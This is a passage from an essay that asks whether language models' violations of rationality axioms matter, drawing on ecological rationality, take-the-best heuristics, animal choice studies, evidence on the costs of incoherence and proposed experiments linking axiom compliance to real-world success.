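A researcher could also try to infer a cost instead of imposing one. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) treats language models as "rationally inattentive", meaning that they trade accuracy against a cost of processing information, and studies this with a revealed preference test. The paper partly motivates this approach by analogy with the attention mechanism inside language models, which gives more weight to some words than to others. The analogy is weak because a standard model has to process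 a word before giving it a low weight, so the low weight saves no processing. As with utility functions, finding a cost that fits the choices wouldn't show that the model takes that cost into account.

### What this means for reasoning mode

Tak and colleagues found that models comply with the axioms more often in reasoning mode, and Andrews counts this among the signs that developers can reduce violations. But compliance scores don't account for the resources used in thinking. The agent in the worked example would raise its share of triples without a cycle from 76% to 95% by thinking, but would end up worse off. The difference between a model's scores with and without reasoning therefore doesn't show in which mode it is more resource-rational.

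Whether reasoning is worthwhile depends on the stakes. One model tested by Tak and colleagues wrote nearly 400 words about whether to take $20 or $30, a choice that needs no thought. Reasoning is more likely to be worthwhile when choosing pension investments. Suppose high reasoning effort adds $1 to the cost of a decision, and one portfolio is worth $100 more to the client than another. The effort pays for itself if it raises the chance of picking the better portfolio by more than one percentage point.

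A model that answers with a single token does about the same amount of computation whether the options are close or far apart, so a decision to think less about close choices can't explain its inconsistency on them either. At most, its developers or users made that decision when they turned reasoning off. They also pay for the tokens, so it makes more sense to ask whether the model and its settings together are resource-rational than whether the model alone is.

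Testing this would require giving a model the same choices at different stakes and token prices, and recording how much it reasons as well as what it chooses. A resource-rational model would think more as the stakes rose and less as the token price rose, and it would violate the axioms mostly on choices where a mistake matters little. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models hardly abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, which is a reason to doubt that current models would pass.

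## Do the results carry over to rationality as fit to an environment?

The results do not reliably carry over, because a method that works well in its environment can break the axioms, and an agent that satisfies all of them can do badly. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) gives an example about beliefs. Someone who assigns a 99% probability to HIV not causing AIDS and 1% to HIV causing it is coherent. Someone who assigns 99.9% to HIV causing AIDS and 1% to it not doing so is incoherent, but much closer to the truth. South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held something like the first view and did not provide timely treatment, and an estimated 330,000 people died as a result.

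### Three accounts of fit

Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and others who study ecological rationality ask which methods succeed in which environments. They identify the agent's goal, list the methods available to it, describe the structure of the environment, and work out when each method does better than the others. The economist Vernon Smith applied the term "ecological rationality" to institutions in his 2002 Nobel lecture. In market experiments, traders who know only what a good is worth to them often end up close to the price at which supply equals demand, without any of them calculating it.

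Martie Haselton and other evolutionary psychologists use the term "adaptive rationality" for biases that reduced the total harm from our ancestors' errors, even if they increased the number of errors. A smoke alarm works this way. If missing a fire is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the chance of a fire is above about 0.1%, so most alarms may be false. The same threshold maximizes expected utility. A person who reacts like the alarm therefore violates a standard of coherence only if their beliefs are also at fault, for example if they are sure each time that there is a fire.

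The psychologist John Anderson's rational analysis (1990) starts from a goal and a model of the environment, assumes as few limits on computation as possible, derives the best behaviour and compares it with what people do. Anderson and Lael Schooler applied this approach to memory and found that the longer it had been since a word last appeared in a *New York Times* headline, the less likely it was to appear the next day, and that this decline resembled the curve of human forgetting. Forgetting may therefore be a good way to keep the information one is most likely to need.

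### Take-the-best

Suppose you have to say which of two cities is larger, and you know whether each has a top-division football team, an airport, and a university. You rank these features, or cues, by how often the city with the feature is larger when the other city lacks it. In this example, the football team is the best cue, followed by the airport and then the university.

| City | Football team | Airport | University |
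|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | unknown | yes | no |
| C | no | yes | yes |

Take-the-best, which uses only the first cue that distinguishes the cities, picks A over C because A has a football team. Counting the cues in each city's favour would give C instead.

A linear rule gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights of the cues a city has. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, A scores 4 and C scores 3, so the linear rule agrees with take-the-best. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, A scores 4 and C scores 5, so the rules disagree. The rules agree on every pair of cities with known cues if each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, as in the first example. Arkes and colleagues cite a study of 51 environments in which this condition, or one of two others that also make the rules agree, held in 90% to 97% of comparisons.

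Take-the-best can also give contradictory answers if it skips any cue that is unknown for one of the two cities being compared. It then ranks B as larger than A (because of the airport), C as larger than B (because of the university) and A as larger than C (because of the football team). At least one of these answers must be wrong. But if C is the largest and A the smallest, two of the three are right, whereas the consistent ranking A, B, C, from largest to smallest, gets all three comparisons wrong. Treating an unknown cue as a "no" would remove the cycle.

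### Why ignoring information can help

Ignoring cues can make predictions more accurate when there is little data to learn from. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth, where the average is taken over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. A simple rule usually has more bias, because it leaves out things that matter, but less variance, because it has less to estimate.

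For example, suppose that with 20 cities to learn from, a simple rule has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, while a rule that weighs every cue has no bias and a variance of 25. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 13 for the simple rule and 25 for the complex one. With 200 cities, each variance might fall to a tenth. The errors would then be 9.4 and 2.5, and the complex rule would be better.

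A language model has seen a vast amount of text about common problems, but may know only a few things about a new user. *Hierarchical Compositionality for An Assistive AI Agent* (Fu and Sridharan, 2026) describes a household assistant designed for the second case. When a user asks for "a fruit", the assistant uses simple heuristics and a short record of the user's habits to guess which fruit they mean. It outperformed systems based on language models alone. But it also had a structured store of knowledge and a logical reasoner, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heuristics. It also doesn't show whether a language model would adopt such rules by itself.

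### When the best choices form a cycle

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that an animal doing everything it can to survive may have intransitive preferences. In the example, an animal uses one unit of energy in each period and gains two if it finds food. It can store up to 40 units and dies if it has none. There are three places to feed:

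| Patch | Chance of finding food | Chance of being killed by a predator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

If its reserves are between 15 and 38 units, the animal should choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

C is better than B because it has more food and the same risk. The other two choices depend on which patch the animal can use later. If A and C are available, it can stay in A, the safe patch, and move to C when its reserves run low. If we ignore the limit on its reserves, an animal that starts with 15 units and feeds only at C would have about a 1 in 14 million chance of ever starving. At B, the chance would be about 1 in 20. An animal that has only A and B should therefore build up its reserves at B before they run low.

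The animal's reserves are the same in all three choices, so hunger can't explain the cycle. But its future differs each time, because feeding at A with C to fall back on is not the same outcome as feeding at A with only B to fall back on. If we count whole futures as outcomes, an animal that maximises its chance of survival has transitive preferences. Unlike some redescriptions, this one can be tested. The cycle should disappear if the same patches will be available tomorrow whichever pair the animal faces today.

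In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) tested a related explanation on starlings. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal after a shorter one. Their preference seemed to depend on which inferior third option the experiment included, but the third options also affected how much the birds had eaten. When the researchers gave extra food to even out the birds' intake, they found no effect of the third option. Extra food also changed the birds' preferences when there was no third option. With only six birds in each group with a third option, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

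Natural selection can also favour giving different answers to the same question. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* discusses an example about nesting sites. Suppose three seasons in four are sunny, when only nests in the valley survive, and the rest are rainy, when only nests on the hill survive. Each surviving nest produces three young. Any one bird has a better chance in the valley, but a family line that always nested there would die out in the first rainy season. The line that grows fastest in the long run puts three-quarters of its nests in the valley, and multiplies by about 1.7 per season. A researcher looking at its choices might take the quarter of nests on the hill for mistakes.

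Choices can also be both consistent and successful. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male flies' choices among genetically distinct lines of females formed a single ranking, and that these choices helped the males produce more offspring.

These examples justify few of the failures in tests of language models. A model that makes each choice between two portfolios in a separate conversation has no reserves to build up and no later choice to prepare for, unless the prompt describes one. It also doesn't belong to a lineage that benefits if different copies place different bets.

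### How much does incoherence cost?

Arkes and colleagues searched for evidence that violating coherence leaves people worse off. None of the 107 articles they found on money pumps and transitivity showed a person being exploited repeatedly. None of 200 publications on independence of irrelevant alternatives and related conditions showed such harm either. They also asked about 1,000 researchers for examples and received ten studies, only one of which they thought deserved a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets as if two events were more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all.

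The best evidence of costs in their review comes from preference reversals. Suppose someone would rather have lottery ticket A than ticket B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader can sell them B for $5, give them A in exchange for B, and buy A back for $3, which leaves them $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on this and related topics, only four tested whether people lost money this way. People did lose money, but they learned to make fewer reversals. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to less than 5% after nine rounds of exploitation.

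Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of evidence for harm doesn't show there is none, since few researchers looked. Their search terms also left out revealed preference tests. In 2014, Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv and colleagues reported that Dutch households that scored one standard deviation higher on the consistency of their budget choices had 15% to 19% more wealth. This is probably the best counter-evidence, although some unmeasured ability could explain both the consistency and the wealth.

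Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared the consistency and accuracy of beliefs about a prostate cancer screening test among 125 academics, most of them economists. The consistency of their probabilities wasn't correlated with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In language models' stock forecasts, by contrast, more coherent models were usually more accurate. The cancer study also provides little evidence about whether worse beliefs lead to worse outcomes, because the men's beliefs about the test's pros and cons didn't explain whether they had taken it, so better beliefs might have made no difference.

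The finding that people learn to avoid exploitation is less reassuring for language models. A model's weights don't normally change between conversations, so a trader who finds a profitable cycle can start a new conversation and use it again, or use it on every copy of the model at once.

Incoherence can also harm someone other than the decision-maker. Arkes and colleagues describe a study in which 27 legal professionals judged rape cases that rested on DNA evidence. When the evidence was expressed as conditional probabilities, 45% found the defendant guilty, compared with 32% when the same evidence was expressed as counts of people. This inconsistency did not harm the legal professionals, but it might have harmed a defendant. Similarly, a model that ranks job applicants differently when their order changes could treat people unfairly, even if the employer using it never notices a loss.

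### What is a language model's environment?

A language model's environment could be the text it learned to predict, the rewards it received in later training, or the tasks people now give it. The first two help explain the model's habits, but those habits have to work on the tasks it is given now.

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used the first in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), which explained errors by GPT-4 and other models through the task of predicting text. As Ku and colleagues describe, their argument was Bayesian. When a model decodes a cipher, the probability of a possible answer is proportional to

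P(coded message | answer) × P(answer).

For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for every wrong answer, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is in ordinary text. But suppose a model can't identify some letters with certainty, and the evidence favours the right answer over a wrong one by 100 to 1. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text, the model will favour the wrong answer by 10 to 1. This is why GPT-4 correctly decoded likely sentences about four times as often as unlikely strings of words. Favouring likely sentences causes errors when the text is random words, although it helps with tasks like reading a smudged letter.

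McCoy and colleagues later tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. It did much better overall, but it was still more accurate, and needed fewer reasoning tokens, when the correct answer was a high-probability sequence of words. Reasoning reduced the influence of the original training task but did not remove it.

Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, make a similar point about animals. Several rules may work equally well in the environment where they evolved, yet some may do very badly in a laboratory. A language model could do badly on an axiom test for the same reason. Asking modest prices, as the models that Tak and colleagues tested did, might please the people who rate answers in training but lose money in a market. A company that wants the model to trade should judge the habit by its results in the market, even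 if it served the model well in training.

### Do models use heuristics that suit their tasks?

The evidence that the results carry over is mostly indirect. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) argues that models acquired human decision heuristics along with human language, because their choices show framing effects similar to those in humans, although these effects varied with the scenario. But similar choices can come from different procedures, and a model might copy a human heuristic in a setting where it doesn't help.

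Studies that measure overall performance have a different limitation. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) tested five models on uncertainty, risk and adapting to changed rules. As the title indicates, they did very well but learned differently from people. However, this success was in psychologists' tasks. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers six fields with questionnaires, tests and games. It treats as a bias any reliance on the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. An ecological test would first check whether the heuristic gives good answers in the environment in question.

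*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that under certain conditions the best policy is to stop after a few cues, exactly as the take-the-best heuristic does. It also predicts that longer reasoning will make a language model's answers worse on such problems, which researchers can test directly.

Language models also appear in research on ecological rationality in people. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model write thousands of realistic learning problems, such as predicting weight from calories eaten. About 75% of the relationships in one set were straight lines, mostly rising ones. The researchers trained a separate neural network on these problems, and it predicted people's behaviour in 15 experiments better than several established theories. Like people, it learned rising straight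 lines most easily. The study tests whether people are adapted to everyday problems, so it doesn't show how well, or by what method, the language model that wrote the problems would solve them.

### A more direct test

Researchers could test whether axiom compliance predicts success by scoring the same models on both. Each model would take tests of transitivity, position bias, independence and GARP, then work in several real environments. It might forecast sales for shops with short records, buy supplies on a fixed budget, schedule repairs, and negotiate with a trader who looks for inconsistencies to exploit. The researchers would measure success by accuracy, money or finished repairs, and leave consistency out of the score.

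A correlation between the two scores would not be enough, because more capable models would probably do better on both. Researchers should also compare versions of one model, some trained to be more consistent and others given the same amount of unrelated training. If the more consistent versions did better only against the trader, that would suggest consistency mainly protects against exploitation. If they also did better at forecasting and scheduling, axiom compliance would be a more useful guide to success in general.

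The same experiment could show whether models adapt their methods. Take-the-best and a linear rule can disagree on pairs like cities A and C, so a model's answers on those pairs would help identify the rule it was using. The researchers could then change the environment so that the best cue no longer outweighed the others combined, and give the model enough examples to reveal the change. An ecologically rational model would start to use the other cues.
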